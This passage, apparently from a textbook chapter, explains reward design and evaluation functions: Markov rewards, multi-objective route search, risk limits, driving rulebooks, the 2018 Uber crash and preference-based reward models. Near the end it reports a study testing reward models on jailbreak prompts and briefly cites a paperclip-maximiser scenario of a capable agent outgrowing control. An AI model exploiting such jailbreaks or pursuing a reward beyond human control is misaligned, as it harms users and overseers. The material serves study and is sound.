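| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | A passenger who prefers the quick ride still does if both bookings carry a 10% chance that no taxi comes |
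| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | At some chance of a very late ride, a passenger is indifferent between gambling on a quick ride and taking an ordinary one |

A person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if some *utility function* gives every outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. We can set the scale by giving the worst ride 0 and the best ride 1. If a passenger finds an ordinary ride as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best ride and a 20% chance of the worst, the ordinary ride's utility is 0.8.

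The theorem doesn't require utility to be a weighted sum. The passenger from the previous section chose a coin toss that ruled out the slow, rough ride, and no weighted sum of speed and smoothness could express that preference. A utility function can express it by giving a fast, smooth ride 1, a slow, rough one 0 and the two mixed rides 0.8 each. The toss she chose then averages 0.8, and the one she rejected averages 0.5.

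### Rewards that arrive step by step

A utility function scores whole rides, whereas a learning system usually receives a reward at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what step-by-step rewards require beyond the four axioms. The axioms alone always allow a designer to reward each step by the change in utility it brings, but that change may depend on everything that happened before. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step, which makes it much easier to compute and to learn from.

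Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if preferences also meet a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It says that a first step t can shrink the difference in value between two continuations by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but cannot enlarge or reverse it. The utility of step t followed by history h is then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. Suppose the rest of a ride is worth 0 to a passenger if it is smooth and −6 if it is rough. A jolt at the start brings the smooth ride down to −3 but leaves the rough one at −6, because one more jolt goes unnoticed. The difference has halved, so a reward of −3 for the jolt and a factor of 0.5 on everything after it give the right totals, −3 + 0.5 × 0 = −3 and −3 + 0.5 × (−6) = −6. If the jolt instead puts the passenger on edge, so that the two rides come to −1 and −10, the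 difference grows from 6 to 9. The factor would have to be 1.5, and no Markov reward fits.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, describes tasks that fail more completely. In a task of the same kind, a taxi passes two junctions in turn, over and over, and can take the north or south road at each. Residents accept only plans that use different roads at the two junctions. If the north and south roads earn n₁ and s₁ at the first junction and n₂ and s₂ at the second, the acceptable plans earn n₁ + s₂ and s₁ + n₂ per lap, and the others earn n₁ + n₂ and s₁ + s₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the two acceptable plans cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. Letting the reward depend on a little more of the past solves this, for example by giving 1 point whenever the taxi takes a different road from the one it took at the previous junction.

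Abel and colleagues' other type of counterexample involves situations that never arise. A company may want a taxi that would stop at a closed level crossing, even though its routes have no crossings. No reward function can rank this taxi above one that would drive on, because both behave identically on those routes and earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that policies with the same outcomes are equally good. If the taxi has even a small chance of meeting a closed crossing, the outcomes differ and a reward function can express the preference.

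### Goals that conflict with the axioms

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate report proofs that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and *modal* tasks. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Whether these proofs refute the reward hypothesis depends partly on whether people should have goals of these three kinds.

Bowling and colleagues give an example about risk that can be adapted to a taxi. On the first half of a trip, the taxi has a 50% chance of saving a minute at the lights. On the second half, it can choose whether to save another. The company wants predictable journeys, so it scores a policy by the average number of minutes saved minus three times the variance. Always saving the second minute gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the score is 0.75. Saving it only when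 the lights didn't save one gives a total of exactly 1 every time, so the score is 1. This is the best policy, but a Markov reward cannot produce it unless the taxi's current state records how the lights went.

Adding that record solves this case, but the formula would also make the company turn down a chance of a faster trip with no risk of a slower one, which violates independence. Saving nothing for certain scores 0, while an even chance of saving a minute or nothing scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. A company that mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes could instead use a curved utility, such as the square root of the minutes saved, which satisfies all four axioms.

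Goals that concern averages over several objectives are harder to dismiss. Suppose a company judges its fleet by its average progress or its average safety margin, whichever is lower. In the three-plan example, A and C each score 0.1, but using each for half the rides gives an average of 0.55 on both measures. Under independence, a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either, so no utility for single rides produces this ranking. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on average risk causes the same conflict, because mixing a risky option with a safe one can bring the average risk under the limit and reverse a preference. The company could treat a whole year of rides as one outcome and use the lower of the year's two averages as its utility, but individual rides would then have no scores of their own.

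A strict order of priority breaks continuity. If safety always comes first, a gamble with any chance of a crash is worse than a slow, safe ride, so no chance of a crash is small enough to make a passenger indifferent between the two. When risk and time can both take any value in a range, no real-valued score can represent such an order even without gambles. At each level of risk, a 20-minute ride must score higher than a 30-minute one, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because every ride at a lower risk must score above every ride at a higher risk. Each gap contains a fraction, so every level of risk would have its own. There are not enough fractions for this, because fractions can be listed first, second, third and so on, while the points of a continuous range cannot.

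If the company measures risk in whole steps, one number is enough to rank rides whose outcomes are certain. Subtracting 1,000 points per step of risk and 1 point per minute puts safety ahead of time for any ride shorter than 1,000 minutes. But when outcomes are uncertain, a 1-in-2,000 chance of an extra step lowers the expected score by only half a point, so search will accept that chance to save a minute. Many companies would too, because a strict priority would let time count only when two routes were exactly equally safe.

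### Writing the number down

Proving that a suitable score exists doesn't tell us how to construct it. If a ride consists of 20 moments, each of one of 10 kinds, there are 10²⁰ possible rides, and the four axioms guarantee only that each has a utility. The fifth axiom reduces the task to finding 20 numbers, a reward and a factor γ for each of the 10 kinds of moment. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing these numbers from preferences that meet all five axioms. Every fact about the past that the reward has to take into account adds to the list. Recording whether there has already been a jolt, for example, doubles the list to 40 numbers.

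Psychologists have long known that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals are distinct from behaviour, and that the theorem concerns goals that people can express rationally. This reply defends the theorem, but a designer can only infer people's goals from their answers and behaviour. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the participants got the reward wrong, even though the goal was precise and the reward had only four numbers.

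Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that describing the squirrel's behaviour as maximising a reward called "survival" doesn't tell an engineer how to build a reward that would produce a squirrel. They add that the engineers of a driverless car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be accountable for its choices. People also disagree about ethics and change their priorities, so nobody should expect to define the right numerical reward at the first attempt.

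### Whether to maximise it

Silver and colleagues illustrate the power of simple rewards with an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues find this strikingly similar to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources and enslaves humanity to make paperclips. If Silver's group is right that many different rewards lead to intelligence, a badly chosen reward can also produce a very capable agent.

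Vamplew and colleagues would give the agent separate rewards for its task, safety and ethics. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. A system that estimates each objective separately could recognise the unfamiliar trade-off and call a person or shut down. Afterwards, it could report which trade-off it had made and what the alternatives were.

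These advantages are real, but they depend on which objectives are listed. If none of the taxi's four separate rewards covers the children, the system will favour the short cut past the school just as much as one with a single total would. The agent must still choose one action, so a formula or a person has to rank the options. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not keep a superhuman system under control.

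### Searching with several objectives

Keeping objectives separate makes search take more computation. When distance is the only objective, A* can discard all but the shortest route to each place. But suppose two partial routes reach a junction with (time, risk) totals of (3, 3) and (2, 5), and the final score is the larger of a route's two totals, with lower being better. The search has to keep both routes, because either could end up with the better score depending on how much time and risk the rest of the journey adds.

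| The rest of the trip adds | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (7, 3), score 7 | (6, 5), score 6 |
| (0, 4) | (3, 7), score 7 | (2, 9), score 9 |

The program has to keep both (2, 5) and (3, 3), because either route may turn out better. It can drop a third route at (4, 5), which is worse than (3, 3) on both measures. If the score were time plus risk, the program could also drop (2, 5), because its total of 7 would stay one higher than the total for (3, 3) whatever came next.

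The number of routes to keep can grow exponentially. Say a road has several sections, and on each the driver can take either a slow, safe lane or a fast, risky one. On the first section, the slow lane adds 1 to time and the fast lane adds 1 to risk, and these amounts double with each further section. Three sections give eight routes, with time and risk totals of (0, 7), (1, 6) and so on up to (7, 0), and none is better than another on both measures. Ten sections give 1,024 such routes, and twenty give more than a million.

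Rounding limits the number of routes the program must keep, but introduces small errors. If the program counts time in whole minutes, it needs only the least risky route for each minute, or at most 60 routes per place for trips under an hour. The limit rises quickly as objectives are added. With four objectives, each rounded to 60 levels, it is 60³ = 216,000 routes per place.

### Choosing after the search

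Once a program has found the Pareto-optimal candidates, it can show them to a person. For AI systems in general, Vamplew and colleagues recommend computing the best policies for all the preferences people might have, choosing one, running it, then reviewing the outcome and choosing again if necessary. The person compares actual results instead of guessing at weights, and can pick a balanced plan such as B.

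This works best with few objectives. Among 1,000 random candidates, on average about 7 are Pareto-optimal with two unrelated objectives, 29 with three and 157 with five. A passenger could look through seven routes, but would need another evaluation function to shorten a list of 157.

A person also can't make each choice when decisions come quickly. Pathare and colleagues trained a simulated lorry that chooses a new action every second, or every four seconds when it changes lanes. Its driving policy takes the weights on safety, driver cost and energy cost as an input, so an operator can set them in advance. During training, the method searches for the weights at which the policies found so far could be improved most. It uses those weights about half the time and earlier ones the rest of the time, so that the policy doesn't lose what it learned from the earlier ones.

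The researchers tested each of their 500 sets of weights five times. They kept the policies that never crashed, except those that another crash-free policy beat on both driver cost and energy cost.

| Traffic | Policies kept | Policies that reached the target in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 |
| Medium | 22 | 11 |
| Heavy | 17 | 5 |

Without traffic, the policies that always arrived offered a useful choice. The slowest averaged 19 metres a second and cost €2.20 for the driver and €1.63 for energy, while the fastest averaged 23 metres a second and cost €1.80 for the driver and €2.35 for energy. The list also included a policy that drove at 1.6 metres a second and never arrived. It was Pareto-optimal because it used only €0.16 of energy, and its driver cost stopped at €2.79 when the simulation reached its time limit. An operator who saw only the two costs might not realise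 that the lorry never arrived.

Setting the weights also doesn't guarantee the best available behaviour for those weights. In a separate test with 50 sets of weights in medium traffic, the best policy the researchers had found for each set scored 0.34 on average, while the policy they got by entering the weights directly scored −0.30 (± 0.38). Because this method simply adds up the weighted objectives, it can also miss balanced plans like B. All the tests took place on a simulated motorway. Training for 750,000 steps took about 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

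Pathare and colleagues used a fixed rule as well as weights for safety. The rule blocks any lane change without enough room in front or behind, whatever the operator's preferences. Without this rule, the method found fewer collision-free policies.

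## Treating safety and robustness as limits instead of costs

The lorry's lane-change rule was a *hard constraint*, a condition that a candidate must meet to be considered. Designers can instead give a crash a very large penalty in the score, but a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose a short cut saves the taxi 120 seconds and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. If the score counts a crash as x lost seconds, the added risk adds an average of x/1,000,000 lost seconds, and search takes the short cut whenever x is below 120 million. That is nearly four years, or £1 million at the 50p a minute of the earlier toll example.

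Giving a crash an infinite cost is no better. Every trip carries some risk of a crash, so every trip scores minus infinity and the taxi never leaves the depot. The score also doesn't distinguish careful trips from reckless ones.

A limit on risk rules out any plan that exceeds it, however much time the plan would save, but has no effect on the choice among plans that stay below it. The company still has to decide how much risk to allow, and how to measure it when nobody knows what the other people on the road will do.

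### Limits on the average

A gate, like those that can reduce a plan's PDMS to zero, works as a limit if the program can determine whether the plan will fail. If the program has only a probability of failure and averages over the possible outcomes, the gate becomes a penalty that higher merit can offset. A plan with no risk and a merit of 0.80 scores 0.80. A plan with a merit of 0.81 and a crash probability of p scores 0.81 × (1 − p) on average, which is higher for any p below 1.2%. Search would therefore accept roughly one crash in 80 trips to gain 0.01 in merit.

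Reinforcement learning researchers often use a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the system earns a reward and separately runs up a cost. They look for the policy π that will

maximise E[R(π)] subject to E[C(π)] ≤ d

where E[R(π)] is the expected total reward, E[C(π)] the expected total cost and d the limit. A common training method turns this into a single score,

E[R(π)] − λ(E[C(π)] − d)

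with a weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, that changes during training. The method raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is below d.

Suppose the taxi can drive briskly, which saves 10 minutes a trip and causes 5 near misses per 1,000 trips, or gently, which saves no time and causes 1. The company allows an average of 2. If the score subtracts λ minutes per trip for each near miss per 1,000 trips, brisk driving scores 10 − 5λ and gentle driving scores −λ, leaving out the constant λd. The two scores are equal at λ = 2.5. When λ is lower, training leads to brisk driving, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is higher, training leads to gentle driving, and λ falls. The best policy within the limit drives briskly on a quarter of trips, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.

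The company's limit implies how many minutes it would give up to avoid a near miss, even though it never had to choose that number. Giving up 2.5 minutes on each of 1,000 trips to avoid one near miss amounts to 2,500 minutes. If that seems far too low, the company can tighten the limit.

Search will go right up to a limit if doing so raises the reward. Driving gently on every trip would have caused half as many near misses. Because the limit applies to the average, the brisk trips can all be in one neighbourhood, where people then face five near misses per 1,000 trips. Training can also exceed the limit many times before λ is high enough, which could cause harm if it takes place on a public road rather than in a simulator.

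A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad event instead of its average cost, for example by requiring that no plan has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision. This stops the company from offsetting a dangerous trip against several safe ones. But it ignores severity, so a collision at 50 km/h counts the same as one at 5 km/h.

### Measuring robustness

A system is *robust* if it performs well in all the conditions it may meet, such as heavy rain, roadworks and other drivers' mistakes. An average over those conditions can hide a lack of robustness. Suppose the company tests two plans for getting the taxi to the airport, each in the same 100 equally likely conditions. With plan A, the taxi arrives 4 minutes late in half of them and 6 minutes late in the rest. With plan B, it arrives 3 minutes late in 95, 33 minutes late in four and 83 minutes late in one.

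| Minutes late | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Value at risk (95%) | 6 | 3 |
| Conditional value at risk (95%) | 6 | 43 |
| Worst case | 6 | 83 |

*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the lowest figure that the plan stays within at least 95% of the time. It favours plan B because it ignores how bad the remaining 5% are. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over that worst 5%, here (4 × 33 + 83)/5 = 43. For a random cost f and a level α, its general definition is

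CVaR = the minimum over b of b + E[max(f − b, 0)]/(1 − α)

For plan B the minimum is at b = 3, which gives 3 + 2/0.05 = 43. A program can search for b and the plan together, so it doesn't have to sort the outcomes of every plan first.

The worst case depends heavily on which conditions the designer includes. If we add a condition in which the motorway closes and both plans arrive three hours late, the plans no longer differ in their worst case.

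These measures can also conflict on safety. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a car travelling at 15 metres a second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them may stumble or step into the road whatever the car does. Others may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, so braking makes it more likely that somebody will step out. The example measures the harm of a collision by the square of the impact speed.

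| Plan | Chance that someone steps out | Harm if they do | Mean | CVaR, worst 1 in 100 | CVaR, worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard and stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move 1 metre sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the same speed is safer on average than slowing down gently, because slowing makes a collision ten times as likely. But slowing is safer when the plans are judged by their average over the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes (the CVaR at that level), which depends only on how bad the collisions are. Two companies that both limit CVaR could therefore rank these plans differently if they average over different fractions of the worst outcomes.

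Stopping and moving sideways both look free of risk only because none of the example's scenarios contains an oncoming car or a car close behind. Wongpiromsarn took the idea for the example from a crash in Romania, where a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and hit an oncoming car.

### Putting rules in order

A hard constraint gives no guidance when every available plan breaks it. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy dealt with this. A *rulebook* is a set of rules, some of which take priority over others. Each rule scores an outcome by how badly the outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule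 that it breaks less badly.

If avoiding collisions ranks above obeying lane markings, the car will cross a double line to avoid an obstacle. If it cannot avoid hitting a person, a rule that measures the kinetic energy transferred to the person still makes braking score better, whereas a pass-fail rule would score every collision the same.

The order of priorities can have surprising effects. In one test, the input to nuTonomy's planner showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, with no time to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way, at a higher speed.

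nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top but considered the order of the other groups open to discussion, and argued that the public should help decide the priorities that concern safety and liability instead of leaving them to engineers.

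Under a strict order, the lower rules hardly ever count, because plans rarely tie exactly on collision risk. Wongpiromsarn's version of rulebooks gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold, and counts only the excess:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

If the threshold for collision risk is one in a million, plans with risks of 0.4 and 0.7 in a million tie at zero, and lane keeping decides between them. Above the threshold, collision risk takes strict priority again, so reducing it from 1.2 to 1.1 in a million outweighs any gain in comfort. A chance constraint that takes priority over an ordinary score is a rulebook with two levels.

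In the pedestrian example, each of the four plans is best under some choice of risk measure and thresholds. If the company accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, keeping the same speed is best because it breaks no other rule. If the company accepts no collisions, the car moves sideways if the lane-keeping threshold allows a metre, and otherwise brakes to a stop.

### Searching and learning with priorities

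*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a search method for such rulebooks. The method divides the space of possible plans into boxes and evaluates the plan at the centre of each. For example, if the risk can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every plan in a box lies within 0.1 of the centre, and the central plan has a risk of 0.5, then no plan in the box has a risk below 0.3. The method discards the box if it has already found a plan with a risk below 0.3, and splits the boxes that remain. It then passes the surviving plans to the next rule. It can stop at any time and give an upper bound on how far its plan is from the best available on each rule.

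Wongpiromsarn applies this to a car merging onto a motorway between two others. Avoiding a collision ranks first, then not making the driver behind brake hard, then keeping a three-second gap, then comfort. An assertive merge may avoid a collision only because the driver behind brakes in time, but it would still count as a success if the score were based only on collisions. The simulated drivers respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all, and the method uses the CVaR of the results for the first three rules.

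The guarantee depends on knowing how quickly the risk can change from one plan to the next. In the motorway test, Wongpiromsarn estimated this rate from pairs of sampled plans and added a safety margin, but the guarantee could still fail if the risk changes more sharply than that between untested plans. The guarantee also covers only the simulated drivers, and real ones may behave differently.

Learning systems also have to cope with noisy estimates of each objective. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) warns that a car with strict priorities may give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and end up standing still. The paper's program estimates a range of outcomes for each action on each objective, from the unluckiest to the luckiest. It finds the best result that any action offers at each level of luck, then rates each action by its average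 distance from these best results. Actions whose ratings differ by no more than a set tolerance count as tied, and the next objective decides between them.

In tests at simulated junctions without traffic lights, the program's objectives were, in order of priority, safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. It was compared with a similar learner trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives.

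| Traffic density | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, priority order | Success, weighted sum | Success, priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 17.5% | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 31.4% | 51.3% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 35.3% | 43.4% | 63.7% |

The priority order did better at every density, but the car still crashed in more than a third of runs in the heaviest traffic. Ranking safety first therefore doesn't ensure that a program learns to drive safely. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for the weighted sum's collision rate in the heaviest traffic.

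Much of the gain came from the choice of tolerance. The table shows results for a tolerance of 0.2. At 0.4, the priority order had a collision rate of 51.2% in the heaviest traffic, hardly better than the weighted sum. A version that compared actions by CVaR, also with a tolerance of 0.4, crashed in 73.8% of runs. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the CVaR version's worse result to reducing the range of outcomes to one number, which discards information and makes comparisons less reliable. So a measure designed to emphasise bad outcomes can make driving more dangerous if the program estimates those outcomes poorly.

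Tolerances can also make rankings circular. Suppose three plans have safety ratings of 0.30, 0.15 and 0, the less safe plans are quicker, and safety differences of up to 0.2 count as ties. The middle plan ranks above the safest because they tie on safety and it is quicker. The quickest plan ranks above the middle one for the same reason. But the safest plan ranks above the quickest, because their safety ratings differ by 0.30. A program can avoid this problem by first removing every plan that is less safe than another by more than the tolerance, then choosing the quickest that remains, which is the middle plan. But if the safest plan weren't available, the same program would choose the least safe one. Wongpiromsarn's fixed thresholds avoid circular rankings because they compare each plan with a set level of risk instead of with the other plans.

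### How much data a limit needs

To enforce a limit of one crash in a million trips, the company has to know whether its taxis meet it. If the probability of a crash is p on each trip, the chance of n trips in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trips without a crash, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 3/n. After a million crash-free trips, the rate could still be as high as about three in a million. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the company needs about three million crash-free trips. With one crash in n trips, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

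This assumes that the trips are independent and represent future ones. A record from dry Arizona may mean little in a snowy city, and a software update can make older trips less informative.

Comparing two versions is harder still. If one crashes once in a million trips on average and the other twice, then after three million trips each, there is about a one-in-five chance that the more dangerous version will have had no more crashes than the safer one. No realistic test could tell a plan with a risk of 0.99 in a million from one with a risk of 1.01 in a million, although a limit of one in a million would allow the first and reject the second.

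Simulation can supply more data, but the worst outcomes are still a small part of it. In 1,000 simulated runs, the CVaR of the worst 1% is an average of only ten runs. Data on common events that predict crashes, such as hard braking, accumulates faster, but the link between hard braking and crashes differed by a factor of ten between Virginia and California.

Rare events are also hard to learn from. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained driving programs on more than 100,000 recorded scenes, nearly all of them uneventful. A program that weighted all the data equally had a collision rate of 16.0% in simulation. The rate fell to 5.5% when training gave more weight to examples on which five simpler models disagreed. This weighting makes better use of the dangerous moments in the records but cannot supply dangers that the records don't contain. A collision rate of 5.5% on 1,000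 test scenes is also far too high to show anything about risks of one in a million.

### Blocking unsafe actions, and false alarms

Designers can also leave the score unchanged and add a filter that checks each chosen action before the system carries it out. If the action looks unsafe, the filter replaces it, usually with braking. A simple filter can work with a learned driving policy that is too complicated for anyone to check, but the filter needs a reliable test of danger and a safe fallback action.

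A filter that guards against every possible hazard brings traffic to a halt. A car that brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 54 km/h, even with no reaction time. If it must always be able to stop for a pedestrian who might step off the kerb 2 metres ahead, it cannot pass anyone on the pavement at more than about 15 km/h. A more permissive filter has to rely on the assumption that most pedestrians will stay where they are, which will occasionally be wrong.

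Suppose a filter brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 km, while real emergencies occur once every 100,000 km. There are then 100 false alarms for each real emergency, so passengers and following drivers will mostly experience the filter as a fault. If one false stop in 1,000 injures somebody, those 100 stops cause 0.1 injuries on average, and the filter reduces injuries overall only if it prevents more than 0.1 per real emergency. A designer who looks only at how often the braking was justified may turn off a filter that reduces injuries overall.

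Uber faced this choice with its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator on board, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

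The board had released its preliminary findings that May. According to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quotes the board as saying this was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking and relied on the operator to intervene.

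IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle. Each time, it treated her as a new object, so it couldn't use her earlier movements to predict a collision. About a second before impact, it determined that it could not avoid hitting whatever was ahead. "Action suppression", a feature Uber's engineers had added to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, then held back any planned braking for one second.

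A second of braking can greatly reduce the harm even when a collision is unavoidable. A car at 39 mph, the speed in the preliminary findings, covers about 17 metres in a second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared over that distance, ignoring brake response time, it hits at about 17 mph with a fifth of the energy. A rule based on impact energy would still have favoured braking at that point.

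Uber's delay also relied on the operator being able to take over in time. According to the preliminary findings, the system wasn't designed to warn her, but IEEE Spectrum reports an alert when the suppression began. Video showed her looking down just before the impact. She began to steer less than a second before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards.

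## Learning the evaluation function from people's judgements and written rules

Nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot gave good advice to a worried parent, but most people who read two answers can say which they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how good people would find an answer. Its prediction then serves as an evaluation function or a reward signal.

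*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made the general case for this approach. The approach assumes that a machine can learn what people want from examples, much as image classifiers learned to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, a passenger who can't drive can still say whether a ride was comfortable. The paper left aside whose preferences the machine should learn and how to weigh one person's against another's.

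### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 60 of 100 prefer B to C. The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A is about 1.4 above B, and B is about 0.4 above C. If C scores 0, B scores about 0.4 and A about 1.8. The formula predicts odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 for A over C, so about 86 of 100 raters should prefer A, although nobody has compared the two.

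Adding 10 to all three scores would not change any of these predictions. A high score means only that people prefer an answer to the alternatives, so all three answers could still be bad.

Developers have too few ratings to work out a score for each answer, so they train a neural network to take a question and an answer and return the score r. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices more probable. Suppose the network gives 0.5 to the answer a rater chose and 1.0 to the one she rejected. These scores imply a probability of only 38% for her choice, so training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. After enough examples, the network can score answers that nobody has rated.

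### What one ranking hides

Raters may disagree because they want different things, but the Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the instructions they followed.

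They imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. We can add numbers for how much each kind of content is worth to each group.

| Content | Worth to high-income users (80%) | Worth to low-income users (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2 |
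| Something else | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The grant information is worth more on average, but 80% of users choose the alternative. Comparisons record which option someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them, so the reward model gives the alternative a higher score, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its count is 0.6. B gets 0.4 against A and 1 against C, so its count is 0.7 and the model ranks it first, even though most raters prefer A. Without C, A would have come first, so the ranking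 of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer includes.

Raters can also gain by giving false answers. If the 60 raters who like A claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins.

No method can always recover each option's average worth from comparisons alone, however many it has, because the same comparisons fit several different averages. Giving less weight to strong feelings also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that it could be dangerous to give a small group influence in proportion to how extreme its preferences are.

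The raters' instructions can be hidden context too. In a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, raters judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half separately and on both together. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with one harmful and one safe response.

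| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness does no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The model trained on both halves of the data recognises them fairly well, but it scores the harmful answer higher for one in four jailbreak prompts.

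The last two rows show the researchers' remedy, a model that predicts a range of possible scores instead of a single number. An answer that some raters would score +3 and others −5 gets a wide range. Judging answers by the lowest 1% of the range penalises those that are helpful but harmful, and requires no information about which instructions the raters followed. It also penalises harmless answers that divide raters, such as a joke that a few people dislike. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

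### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

If developers know which objectives raters have in mind, they can collect a separate label for each. A rater who gives one overall preference has to weigh the objectives alone, and the trade-off rate is whatever that person used. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which somebody asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One response answers in full, and the other refuses and explains the legal consequences. The refusal is safer, but the full answer is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked.

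Dai and colleagues asked paid raters to judge helpfulness and safety separately, then repeated the exercise with a single overall preference. Raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness, 66.5% on safety and 61.7% on overall preference. Researchers who checked a sample of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

A system with separate scores still has to use them to make one decision. Meta's Llama 2, released in the same year, also used different reward models for different qualities, and Dai and colleagues object that people had to adjust the weights between them by hand. Safe RLHF uses a limit instead, with a reward model that scores helpfulness and a *cost model* that scores harm. (RLHF stands for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual name for training against a reward model.)

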